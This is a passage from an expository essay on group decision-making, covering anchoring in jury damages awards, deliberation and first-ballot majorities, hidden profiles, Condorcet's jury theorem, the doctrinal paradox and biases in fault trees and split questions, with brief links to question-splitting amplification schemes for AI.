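| Plaintiff's demand | 18 | 0.82 | 0.48 to 1.16 |
| Prosecutor's demand | 9 | 0.51 | −1.64 to 2.65 |
| Defendant's counteroffer | 4 | 0.24 | −0.30 to 0.79 |
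| Other numbers | 20 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.58 |

Bystranowski and colleagues concluded that awards still move toward very high demands, though such demands may have somewhat less effect. In the combined data, moderate anchors had the largest effects, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some researchers have suggested instead that an absurd demand backfires and lowers the award.

Legal training offers little protection against anchoring. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people in both kinds of comparison, but neither difference was statistically significant. The Law Project describes an experiment in which judges who learned of a figure from settlement talks awarded about 172% more, despite an explicit reminder to ignore it. In German experiments by Englich and colleagues, participants, including professional judges, gave sentences closer to the prosecutor's demand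 even when they knew that it was random.

Those random-number experiments were small, and the wider literature suggests some caution about them. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effects from all areas of research, many times the number in the legal studies. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations and stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. But effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured something different from the quantity in question, or just happened to be in view. A plaintiff's demand has none of these weaknesses, because it is in dollars, concerns the case, and is backed by a lawyer's reasons.

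### Answering one number with another

A defence lawyer can offer a lower figure, but risks appearing to concede that the client owes something. Researchers tested several defence strategies in the later simulations. They combined each mock juror's decision with eleven others chosen at random to form a "jury", so the results show the effect of anchoring without any further shift from deliberation. The choice of strategy made some difference when the plaintiff had asked for a modest sum, but none of the strategies effectively countered a high demand.

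The meta-analysis is only a little more encouraging. In studies with a no-anchor control group, the main anchor's effect was 0.40 standard deviations when a second number (a counter-anchor) opposed it and 0.63 when it stood alone. In studies that compared high and low anchors, however, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (1.18) than without one (0.84). The two groups of studies had only eight and ten counter-anchor results, respectively, so the contradiction may be noise.

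In a preregistered experiment, 475 German law students saw sentencing recommendations from both prosecution and defence, in varying order. Both recommendations influenced their decisions but the order had no effect, as if the students had merged the two numbers into one anchor. This casts doubt on Bystranowski and colleagues' view that speaking first favours the party that brings the case. If the result holds for damages, a plaintiff's advantage comes less from going first than from being able to name a sum as far above a reasonable award as they like, while the defendant cannot go below zero.

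Some American trial consultants say that plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly withdraw the claim for past economic losses just before trial, so that jurors never hear about $20,000 in medical bills before considering millions for pain and suffering. This evidence is anecdotal, but the practice makes sense if the bills would have served as a low anchor.

The way a lawyer expresses a sum can also affect the award. In one experiment, 180 jury-eligible people considered an award for two years of pain and suffering. Some heard a request for $175,000, some heard about the same total expressed as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month, and others heard no request. Awards were higher with the lump sum and the hourly rate than with the monthly rate or no request. Awards also varied more with the hourly rate than with the monthly rate, perhaps because people converted the hourly rate to a total in different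 ways.

### Ways to supply a scale

The simplest remedy is to bar lawyers from suggesting a number to the jury. A 2025 Georgia law does this, with some exceptions, for noneconomic damages such as those for pain and suffering. The Doctors Company (2026), an insurer of doctors and so an interested party, counts the law as progress and notes a Pennsylvania bill that would permit such requests. A ban removes one anchor but leaves jurors without a scale for setting damages. In a 1999 mock-jury study by Hastie and colleagues, some participants admitted basing their calculations on numbers from the defendant's financial statement. Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that people in no-anchor control groups do something similar, each with a different number, which would make their answers more scattered.

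A cap on damages puts an upper bound on the scale, but jurors who know the cap may treat it as a target. Caps had the largest average anchoring effect in the table, although that figure rests on only five results. A cap meant to restrain awards could therefore raise them in minor cases. The meta-analysis found that bounded scales did not consistently reduce anchoring, which was stronger than on open scales in one group of studies and weaker in the other.

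A rating scale is a different kind of bound, because it lets jurors report the judgment they share without choosing a sum. In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade drew on a study of 899 people to propose that a court should convert jurors' ratings into dollars. Whoever set the conversion rate could set it badly, but the error would be the same in every case, so a legislature or court could see it and correct it. Deliberation pushes ratings toward the extremes too, so it would be safer to collect them before the jurors talk.

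Comparison cases address the missing scale more directly. Bystranowski and colleagues favour telling decision-makers the average award for the type of case, an idea from earlier work by Saks and colleagues. This deliberately anchors them on a number they have good reason to consider relevant. Bystranowski and colleagues also thought that presenting several salient numbers might weaken the effect of any one, but only two results bear on this. The choice of comparison cases also matters. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argued that people who judge one category of case at a time produce awards that make little sense across categories. An average taken only from similar cases would preserve that incoherence.

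Another approach is to give jurors amounts whose size they can grasp, such as a typical year's income. Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna suggest that jurors first decide whether an injury deserves a low, medium or high award and then look for a number that feels low, medium or high. In three experiments with 197, 476 and 391 mock jurors, those who received no guidance still gave more for severe concussions than for mild ones, so they had grasped the difference that mattered. But a meaningful number is also a stronger anchor, so this remedy depends on the judgment of whoever picks the number. In a 2015 study by Reyna and colleagues, high and low reference amounts moved awards 0.93 standard deviations apart when the amounts were meaningful and 0.54 when they were not.

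Warning people about anchoring and holding them accountable for accuracy have each had some success in legal experiments, though Bystranowski and colleagues found too few studies to combine. In Schley and Weingarten's broader data, incentives and attempts to correct the bias were associated with smaller anchoring effects, which supports the idea that such measures can help.

### When discussion enlarges an error

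Suppose jurors agree about how bad a case is but each has a personal dollar scale. Measure awards in powers of ten, so that a tenfold difference counts as 1, and let s² be the variance of the personal scales. If n jurors simply average their answers on this measure, the squared difference between their result and the average of the whole population is typically s²/n. Now let deliberation shift each jury upward by an average of c, with the size of the shift varying between juries by a variance of t². If the shift does not depend on where the jury started, the typical squared difference becomes

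**s²/n + t² + c²**

With six jurors and s = 1, simple averaging gives 0.167. If deliberation doubles the typical award (c = 0.3) and the shift varies by a similar factor (t = 0.3), the total is about 0.35, roughly twice as much. Adding jurors reduces only the first term. A plaintiff's demand may reduce s² by giving everyone the same starting point, but it increases c, an error that every juror in the trial shares.

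Deliberation can be worth this drawback when jurors have facts to exchange. They have almost none to exchange when setting a dollar amount, because each juror already knows how bad the case is and nobody knows the right scale. Discussion is therefore likely to enlarge an error when people agree on how cases rank but lack a common unit, and when one side is easier to argue. People who rate the seriousness of a flaw or the size of a risk on an undefined scale meet the first condition as fully as jurors do. Asking them to place a new case among several with agreed values would instead use the ranking they share.

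## Juries reaching verdicts: first majorities and unshared evidence

Jurors choosing between guilty and not guilty don't need the scale that jurors setting damages lack. Their decisions are also easier to trace, because researchers can compare the first ballot with the final verdict. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this in *The American Jury* (1966), reconstructing the first ballots from interviews with jurors in 225 trials. They found that the side with the majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time, and they called the outcome of deliberation "pre-determined".

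Later research supports the number. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and also put the figure at about 90%. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans) analysed questionnaires from jurors in 367 felony trials in four large American courts. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority (at least 8 of 12, for example) favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a majority of that size favoured acquittal.

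This pattern doesn't show that deliberation is pointless. Strong evidence convinces most jurors before they talk and should convince most of the others afterwards, so both careful and conformist juries would produce it. The first ballot may also come after jurors have had time to influence each other. In a 1983 study by Hastie and colleagues, 28% of juries voted as soon as they entered the room, but 35% voted only after extensive discussion. In the trials Waters and Hans studied, 24% of jurors said they changed their minds during deliberation.

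### Close cases

Deliberation matters most when the first ballot is close. Devine and colleagues pooled the studies that recorded both jurors' first preferences and the verdict. The results below are for six-person juries, nearly all of them mock juries. A hung jury is one that fails to agree.

| First split (guilty to not guilty) | Juries | Guilty | Not guilty | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
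| 4 to 2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 to 3 | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 to 4 | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 to 5 | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Majorities of four usually prevailed when they favoured acquittal, but less than half the time when they favoured conviction. One plausible reason is that a juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt. For twelve-person juries that did not hang, Devine and colleagues judged the verdict "basically a toss-up" when eight or nine jurors favoured conviction at the start.

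This lean toward acquittal may be weaker in real trials. In one field study, 5 of 10 evenly split juries convicted, and in another, 71% of 24 did. Waters and Hans found no such lean in their data. Real juries also hang much less often than mock ones.

Majorities could win through social pressure or because they have more people to make their arguments. Stasser and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 1984 by having two members of a two-thirds majority argue for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the number of people who had first favoured it. Another study found that what jurors said had its greatest effect on the first of three charges, and reviewers of that study thought faction size mattered more for later votes. Social pressure therefore probably also plays a part, at least once factions have begun to form.

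Small changes in procedure can also decide a close case. In evenly split mock juries that voted one person at a time, 75% acquitted when the jurors for acquittal voted first, and 61% acquitted when the jurors for conviction voted first. In 1995, Kameda and Sugimori gave a capital case to six-person juries that were initially split four to two. Juries that discussed it together usually chose the death penalty. Other juries first met in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, so they formed a majority there. None of these juries chose the death penalty, and most hung. The evidence and initial opinions were the same, so the difference came from how the organisers divided the jury.

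Unanimous verdicts can also hide disagreement. By Waters and Hans's most conservative measure, 38% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently alone. Some of these jurors may have been describing their view before deliberation, and may no longer have disagreed by the end.

### Pooled memory

Jurors can help each other remember. *Jury Research in America* reports that discussion improves a jury's collective understanding and recall of the evidence, although most jurors keep the opinion they brought into the room. Suppose each of k people who heard a fact has an independent chance m of remembering and mentioning it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

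**1 − (1 − m)ᵏ**

If each juror has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact they heard, a fact that all twelve heard has a 99.8% chance of coming up. This helps explain why Devine and colleagues found juries fairly good at reviewing the facts and correcting members' factual errors. Juries did much worse with the judge's instructions, which they often seriously misunderstood, because discussion can correct a mistake only if some juror knows better and speaks up.

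The same formula gives a fact that only one person knows just a 40% chance of coming up, however large the group. This weakness affects juries less than it affects committees whose members have different expertise, because jurors all sit through the same trial. But a detail that only one juror noticed is just as likely to go unmentioned.

### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a problem in which the group's combined information favours one option but each member's own information favours another. Suppose three people are choosing between the two transit designs from earlier, and all the facts below matter equally.

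| Member | Knows in favour of B | Knows in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | It is cheaper; it opens sooner | It reaches the hospital |
| Ben | It is cheaper; it opens sooner | It avoids the flood zone |
| Carla | It is cheaper; it opens sooner | It has room for more trains |

Each member knows two facts for B and one for A, so all three would vote for B. Together they know three facts for A and only two for B. If everyone has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know, each shared fact comes up 78% of the time and each unshared fact 40%. On average, the group hears about 1.6 facts for B and 1.2 for A, so even a discussion with no advocacy leans toward B, the worse design. People who argue for the option they already prefer will make the imbalance worse.

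Stasser and Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). University students met in groups of four to choose a student president from three candidates, each with a profile of 16 items. Independent ratings had established which items were desirable. Candidate A had eight positive items, B and C had four each, and all three had four negative items.

In some groups, every member saw the full profiles. In other groups, each member saw only two of A's eight positive items but all four negative ones. The researchers distributed the remaining information so that members of some of these groups tended to favour B, while members of others were split between B and C. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the researchers warned in the instructions that members might have different facts. The students handed back the profiles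 before the discussion, so they had to rely on memory.

| What members saw | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion strengthened whatever preference a group began with. Across all conditions, 31 groups began with at least three of their four members supporting the same candidate, and that candidate won in 30 of them. Kalven and Zeisel found much the same pattern, but here the first majority was usually wrong by the group's own evidence. The fact that first majorities usually win therefore doesn't show that they are right.

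Stasser and Titus expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to draw out the facts about A, but it did not. Every group with partial profiles that chose A happened to start with at least two members who favoured it. In those conditions, members recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, but no more of its bad points. Most members already knew the good points, whereas hearing the bad ones could have changed their minds.

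In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups mentioned shared information more than private information by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Decisions were better when more of the available private information came up, and the amount covered mattered more than the share of the discussion that private information took up.

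Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern when groups of three tried to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than private ones, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Sharing all the relevant information would solve only part of the problem, because people tend to judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. Later experiments suggest that this tendency alone would keep almost half of fully informed groups from choosing the best option. Collecting the facts before asking anyone for a preference would be safer. These experiments define the best option by the balance of the information supplied. Most real decisions have no standard this clear, but it lets researchers tell whether a group chose correctly.

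### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group can avoid the problems of discussion by voting without any. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how well this could go. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and one voter's being right or wrong says nothing about whether another is right, once the true answer is fixed. The chance that the majority is right is

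**P(n) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one half (and below 1), P(n) rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. At p = 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half (and above 0), P(n) falls toward 0 as voters are added in twos. At p = 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. People voting on a hidden profile would have a p below one half.

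Jurors are not independent in the sense the theorem requires, because they all see the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and argue that it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a revised theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In a later essay, *Jury Theorems* (2019), they describe a fundamental tension between the assumptions of independence and competence.

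Suppose, for example, that the evidence points toward the truth in 90% of trials, and in those trials each juror is right 70% of the time. In the other 10%, the evidence is misleading and each juror is right 30% of the time. Given the evidence, jurors judge independently. A single juror is right in 66% of all trials, so jurors look competent overall. But their errors are correlated across trials, because misleading evidence makes every juror more likely to err. Within the misleading trials alone, their errors are independent, but each juror is wrong more often than right.

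In this example, the majority on an 11-person jury is right about 84% of the time, and adding jurors can never raise that above 90%. A larger jury gets more of the ordinary trials right but also more of the misleading ones wrong. Raising that limit requires better evidence or better reasoning about it. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore see an important role for deliberation and education, which seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version.

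### Strategic voting under unanimity

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that voters report their own judgments honestly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule can give jurors a reason to vote against their own judgments, even when they all want the right verdict. Under this rule a single juror with doubts can block a conviction, which seems to protect the innocent, but a juror who considers when that veto would matter may decide not to use it.

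Suppose six jurors each receive one private clue, which is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. A conviction needs all six votes; otherwise the defendant is acquitted. One juror's clue points to innocence. This juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other five vote guilty. If those five are following their clues, there are five clues for guilt and one for innocence. The odds of guilt are then (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, so the juror should vote to convict.

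If everyone ignored their clues in this way, the five guilty votes would carry no information and the juror should go back to following the clue. The balance lies in between. Let x be the probability that a juror with an innocent clue votes guilty anyway, while jurors with guilty clues always vote guilty. Each juror then votes guilty with probability b = 0.7 + 0.3x if the defendant is guilty and a = 0.3 + 0.7x if not. A juror with an innocent clue is indifferent when five guilty votes exactly offset it:

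**(b/a)⁵ = 7/3**

This makes x about 0.65. The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability a⁶ and acquits a guilty one with probability 1 − b⁶.

| Rule and behaviour, six jurors | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all follow their clues | 0.07% | 88% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 19% | 48% |
| Four votes to convict, all follow their clues | 7% | 26% |

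Requiring four votes leads to fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than strategic voting under unanimity. Adding jurors makes wrongful convictions more common, from 14% with three jurors to 21% with twelve. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise showed that larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

The danger depends heavily on the standard of proof. If the jurors want to be 90% sure before convicting, a strategic jury of twelve convicts only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, though it acquits about 86% of guilty ones. But if all the jurors followed their clues, they would convict fewer than one in a million innocent defendants.

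The model also leaves out that jurors can talk and that a jury that fails to agree usually produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added these features and identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by departing from it if the others vote honestly. When jurors vote honestly under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. With mistrials, a juror's vote also matters when everyone else votes to acquit, which gives a juror with a clue pointing to innocence a reason to follow it. Jurors who share their clues before voting also no longer have to infer them from how the others might vote.

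Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory, varying the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether people deliberated before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

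A model in which people sometimes make mistakes can account for both results. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. In the six-juror example, each strategic juror votes to convict an innocent defendant about 76% of the time. If mistakes reduced that to 60%, jurors would still often vote against their own evidence, but the rate of wrongful conviction would fall from 19% to about 5%, below the 7% for a four-vote rule.

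## Splitting a question and recombining the answers: courts and fault trees

A jury in a criminal trial usually answers one question, guilty or not guilty. Many other decisions depend on several linked questions, and amplification schemes split questions deliberately. The answers to the parts may then be inconsistent, or the list of parts may leave out something important.

### The doctrinal paradox

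Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it, and not otherwise. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described a court that votes like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
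| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict the law they are all applying. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability and the defendant wins. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the contract and the breach, the court draws the conclusion, and the defendant loses. Lawyers call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. It arises because only judge 3 belongs to both the majority on the contract and the majority on the breach.

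The conflict is even sharper in a hypothetical case from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002). Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore has a majority, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

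A group can also run into the problem when it votes on the linked questions at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, its earlier decisions may already commit it to an answer that most members reject.

### Which procedure is more often right

Suppose each of the three judges is right about each element of the case 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The chance that the court reaches the correct verdict is then:

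| True state of the case | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach (liable) | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two (not liable) | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither (not liable) | 95.3% | 97.7% |

If all four combinations of contract and breach are equally likely, both procedures are right about 81% of the time. The premise-based court misses fewer liable defendants but wrongly holds more defendants liable.

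With 101 judges, the premise-based court would almost never err, but the conclusion-based court would still find only about 42% of liable defendants liable. A single judge recognises both elements only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and by Condorcet's theorem, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time.

This favours question trees, which are premise-based by construction. The person at the top receives answers to the subquestions and does not see how the people below would have answered the main question. But the calculation assumes that the premises are the right ones and that nothing else matters. If a judge votes "not liable" because of a fact that falls under neither premise, a premise-based court ignores that useful information.

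### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a cleverer voting rule could avoid the paradox. They required the group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete group accepts either each proposition on its agenda or that proposition's negation, and a consistent group never accepts both. A deductively closed group also accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it has accepted. They then set three conditions on the rule:

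- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments meet the same three standards.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

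List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all these demands when a group of two or more people judges at least two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The contract case contains most of the proof. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "it is not the case that there were both". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, the first two entail that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there were both, which entails a valid contract, a statement it did not accept. A two-thirds rule or any other threshold fails in the same way, so the problem is not specific to majority voting.

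### Ways out, and what each one costs

Every way out gives up at least one of these demands. A group can give up universal domain if its members' disagreements are orderly enough. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) identified one pattern that avoids the paradox, called unidimensional alignment. Members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group ends up with that person's judgments, which are consistent. The three judges can't form such a line. Judge 3, the only one who finds the defendant liable, would have to stand at an end, and the votes on one of the premises would then not split into two sides.

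Deliberation may bring people closer to this pattern, but the mock juries that moved toward extremes are a reason not to count on it. Another option is to give up anonymity and let one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict and with a right of appeal. This restores consistency but makes the result depend heavily on that person.

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some propositions and deduces the rest. It works well if members agree on which propositions to treat as premises. If they disagree, whoever chooses the premises may decide the case. For example, a judge who is sure that the defendant should not be liable could start from that and conclude that one of the premises must be false.

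A group can instead give up completeness and accept only propositions with very broad support. If it votes on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, List and Pettit report that a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's judgments are consistent, so the accepted propositions are too. With three propositions, nine judges would need a majority of at least seven. A court of three would need unanimity, so it would decide none of the propositions in the contract case.

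The group's remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to refuse to draw conclusions that follow from what it has accepted. List and Pettit regard both as too irrational to guide action.

### Fault trees with missing branches

The doctrinal paradox arises even when everybody has the right list of subquestions. Engineers who study accidents often have to make the list themselves by drawing fault trees, which start with a failure and branch into its possible causes. They then estimate how likely each branch is.

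Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete. In one experiment, car mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of 100 such cases belonged to each of seven main branches, one of which was a catch-all for other problems. Another group of mechanics saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. Their estimate for the catch-all should have been higher by the number of cases the first group assigned to those three branches, but it was higher by only about half that number.

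Suppose the first group assigns 40 cases to the three branches and 6 to the catch-all. The second group should assign 46 cases to the catch-all, but if it makes only half the proper increase, it would assign 26. The other 20 cases go to the remaining branches, so each of those looks more common than it is. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005), report this pattern among both novices and experts.

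Fischhoff and colleagues wrote that the most dramatic result was "subjects' inability to appreciate how much had been omitted". A contributor to the System Safety mailing list quotes this remark in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* and argues that expert reviewers face the same danger with real safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease examined three safety cases for logical fallacies and found that all three omitted evidence.

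A reviewer who checks each branch of a fault tree will not discover that a branch is missing. It is somewhat encouraging that the mechanics in the experiment moved some cases to the catch-all, but they moved too few, and someone who saw only the shorter tree could not have known this from the estimates.

### Support theory

One explanation of the missing-branch effect is that people forget causes they can't see. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a more general account in which people judge the probability of a description, and different descriptions of the same event can therefore seem more or less likely. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

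**judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))**

Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support. In later work on the theory, Brenner and Koehler distinguish an implicit disjunction, such as "the line will open late", from an explicit one that lists the components, such as "late because of tunnelling problems, a contract dispute, faulty signals or anything else". Suppose "late" and "on time" each have a support of 3, so an engineer puts the chance of a delay at 50%. If the explicit list raises the support for a delay to 4.5, the engineer's estimate rises to 60%, although the event is the same. Listing the ways the line could open on time would push the estimate down.

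The effect is stronger when several people each judge one part. For example, four equally good firms might compete for the tunnel contract, with a different person estimating each firm's chances. Each person gives their assigned firm a support of 1. "Another firm will win" should get a support of 3, but it gets only 2 because the person doesn't consider the other firms individually. Each person therefore estimates a 1/3 chance, and the four estimates add up to 133%.

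A person who combines these answers can divide each by the total and get the correct figure of 25% for every firm. But this correction assumes that the list is complete and that people exaggerate every part to a similar degree. If a fifth firm is missing, the corrected numbers still add up to 100%, which hides the omission.

Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies ("how many of 100 cases") than when they judged probabilities. Later experiments found that unpacking an event into untypical examples can lower the estimate. An engineer who hears "late because builders uncover a Roman mosaic, or for some other reason" may think mainly of the mosaic and judge a delay less likely.

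### Partition dependence

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, gave a simpler explanation for why the shape of a tree matters. They proposed that people start by giving every branch an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the equal shares an "ignorance prior" and the resulting bias "partition dependence".

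In one study they asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make such estimates, how large the society would be in five years. One group divided its probability among five ranges, only the last of which was above 1,000 members. Another group had one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

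The way branches were divided affected business students' estimates more when they knew less about the subject, even though they had already studied probability and decision trees. The students estimated the probabilities of different year-end closing values for two stock indexes. When one of four branches covered all values up to 4,000, the median estimate for those values was 25% for both indexes. When three of the four branches covered the same values, the median was 50% for the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, and 75% for the Jakarta index, about which they knew almost nothing.

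A small model makes these results comparable. Let b be what a person would say without any pull from the tree, and let w be the weight on equal shares. For an event that takes up m of n branches,

**judged probability = (1 − w)b + w(m/n)**

The two versions of each question give two equations, which we can solve for w:

| Question | Small share of branches | Large share of branches | w |
|---|---|---|---|
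| Society above 1,000, decision analysts | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ up to 4,000, students | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index up to 4,000, students | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |

These values are rough because they compare medians from different people. On this model, the students' estimates for Jakarta contain no information about Jakarta. They reflect only the number of branches on the page, and averaging estimates from more students like them would reflect that number more precisely.

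Forgetting can't fully explain this. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top a ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the description did not raise the estimate, but giving each of them a separate branch did. If the branches had worked only by reminding people of schools they had forgotten, naming the schools in the description should have raised the estimate too.

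Wording alone can suggest a different way to divide the same question. Fox and Rottenstreich asked students for the probability that the temperature on Sunday would be higher than on any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

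In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans online. Most of the probability questions again showed the wording effect, though it was weaker than in the original. One question and a study of betting choices gave no consistent support. The effect is real but less dependable than the original work suggested. They did not test the effect of drawing extra branches, which matters more directly to anyone who splits up a question.

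People divide importance among criteria much as they divide probability among events. In a 1988 study by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, business students comparing hypothetical jobs gave job security a weight of 0.30. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the particular post, another group gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44. Anyone who scores AI answers against a list of criteria could shift the result by splitting one criterion into two.

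Partition dependence is easier to correct than a missing branch, because the organiser knows how many branches the tree has. The organiser can give different people different divisions of the same range and see how much the answers change. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) develops a related model and reports preliminary evidence that a correction based on it works.

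The equation above shows why a correction is possible. Suppose a person separately answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the society will have more than 1,000 members, and whether it will have more than 1,200. Both answers contain the same pull toward one half, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference is still too small by the factor 1 − w, but it no longer depends on how many ranges the organiser drew.

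### Long chains of steps

Splitting a question also creates more places to go wrong. If an argument has n steps, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ:

| Steps | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 99% | Each right 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

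A hundred steps that are each 99% reliable will thus all be correct only 37% of the time. To get all hundred right 90% of the time, people could make only about one error in 950 steps. Few of the human judgments in earlier sections are anywhere near that reliable.

The chain's reliability depends heavily on whether its steps fail independently. If every step failed on the same 1% of arguments, the whole chain would be right 99% of the time. If the errors never overlapped, so that every argument had exactly one bad step, the chain would never be right, even though each step was still 99% reliable. Correlated errors can therefore help in a chain, although they do much harm when people average their answers to one question.

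The figures also assume that one wrong step ruins the answer. That is true of a proof, and of the weakest-link rule that Ought later used, under which an argument fails if any step is rejected. Under that rule, an argument of 100 good steps would fail 63% of the time if judges wrongly rejected 1% of good steps. In other trees, the answer can survive a wrong step. For example, a mistake about one group of riders may not change which transit design is better.

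### What redundancy can repair

The natural remedy is to have several people answer each subquestion. If three independent judges answer each one and each judge is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. The chance that all 100 steps are right rises from 37% to 97%, but this requires 300 judgments instead of 100.

The extra judgments can make the result worse if they are used at the wrong stage. Suppose the final answer is yes or no, any wrong step reverses it, and the organiser uses the same 300 judgments to run the whole chain three times and take a majority of the final answers. Each chain is right 37% of the time, so the majority is right only about 30% of the time. Voting has to happen while the individual answers are still more often right than wrong. If the final answer were a number or a design, broken chains might all give different answers, and a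 match between two chains would be more informative.

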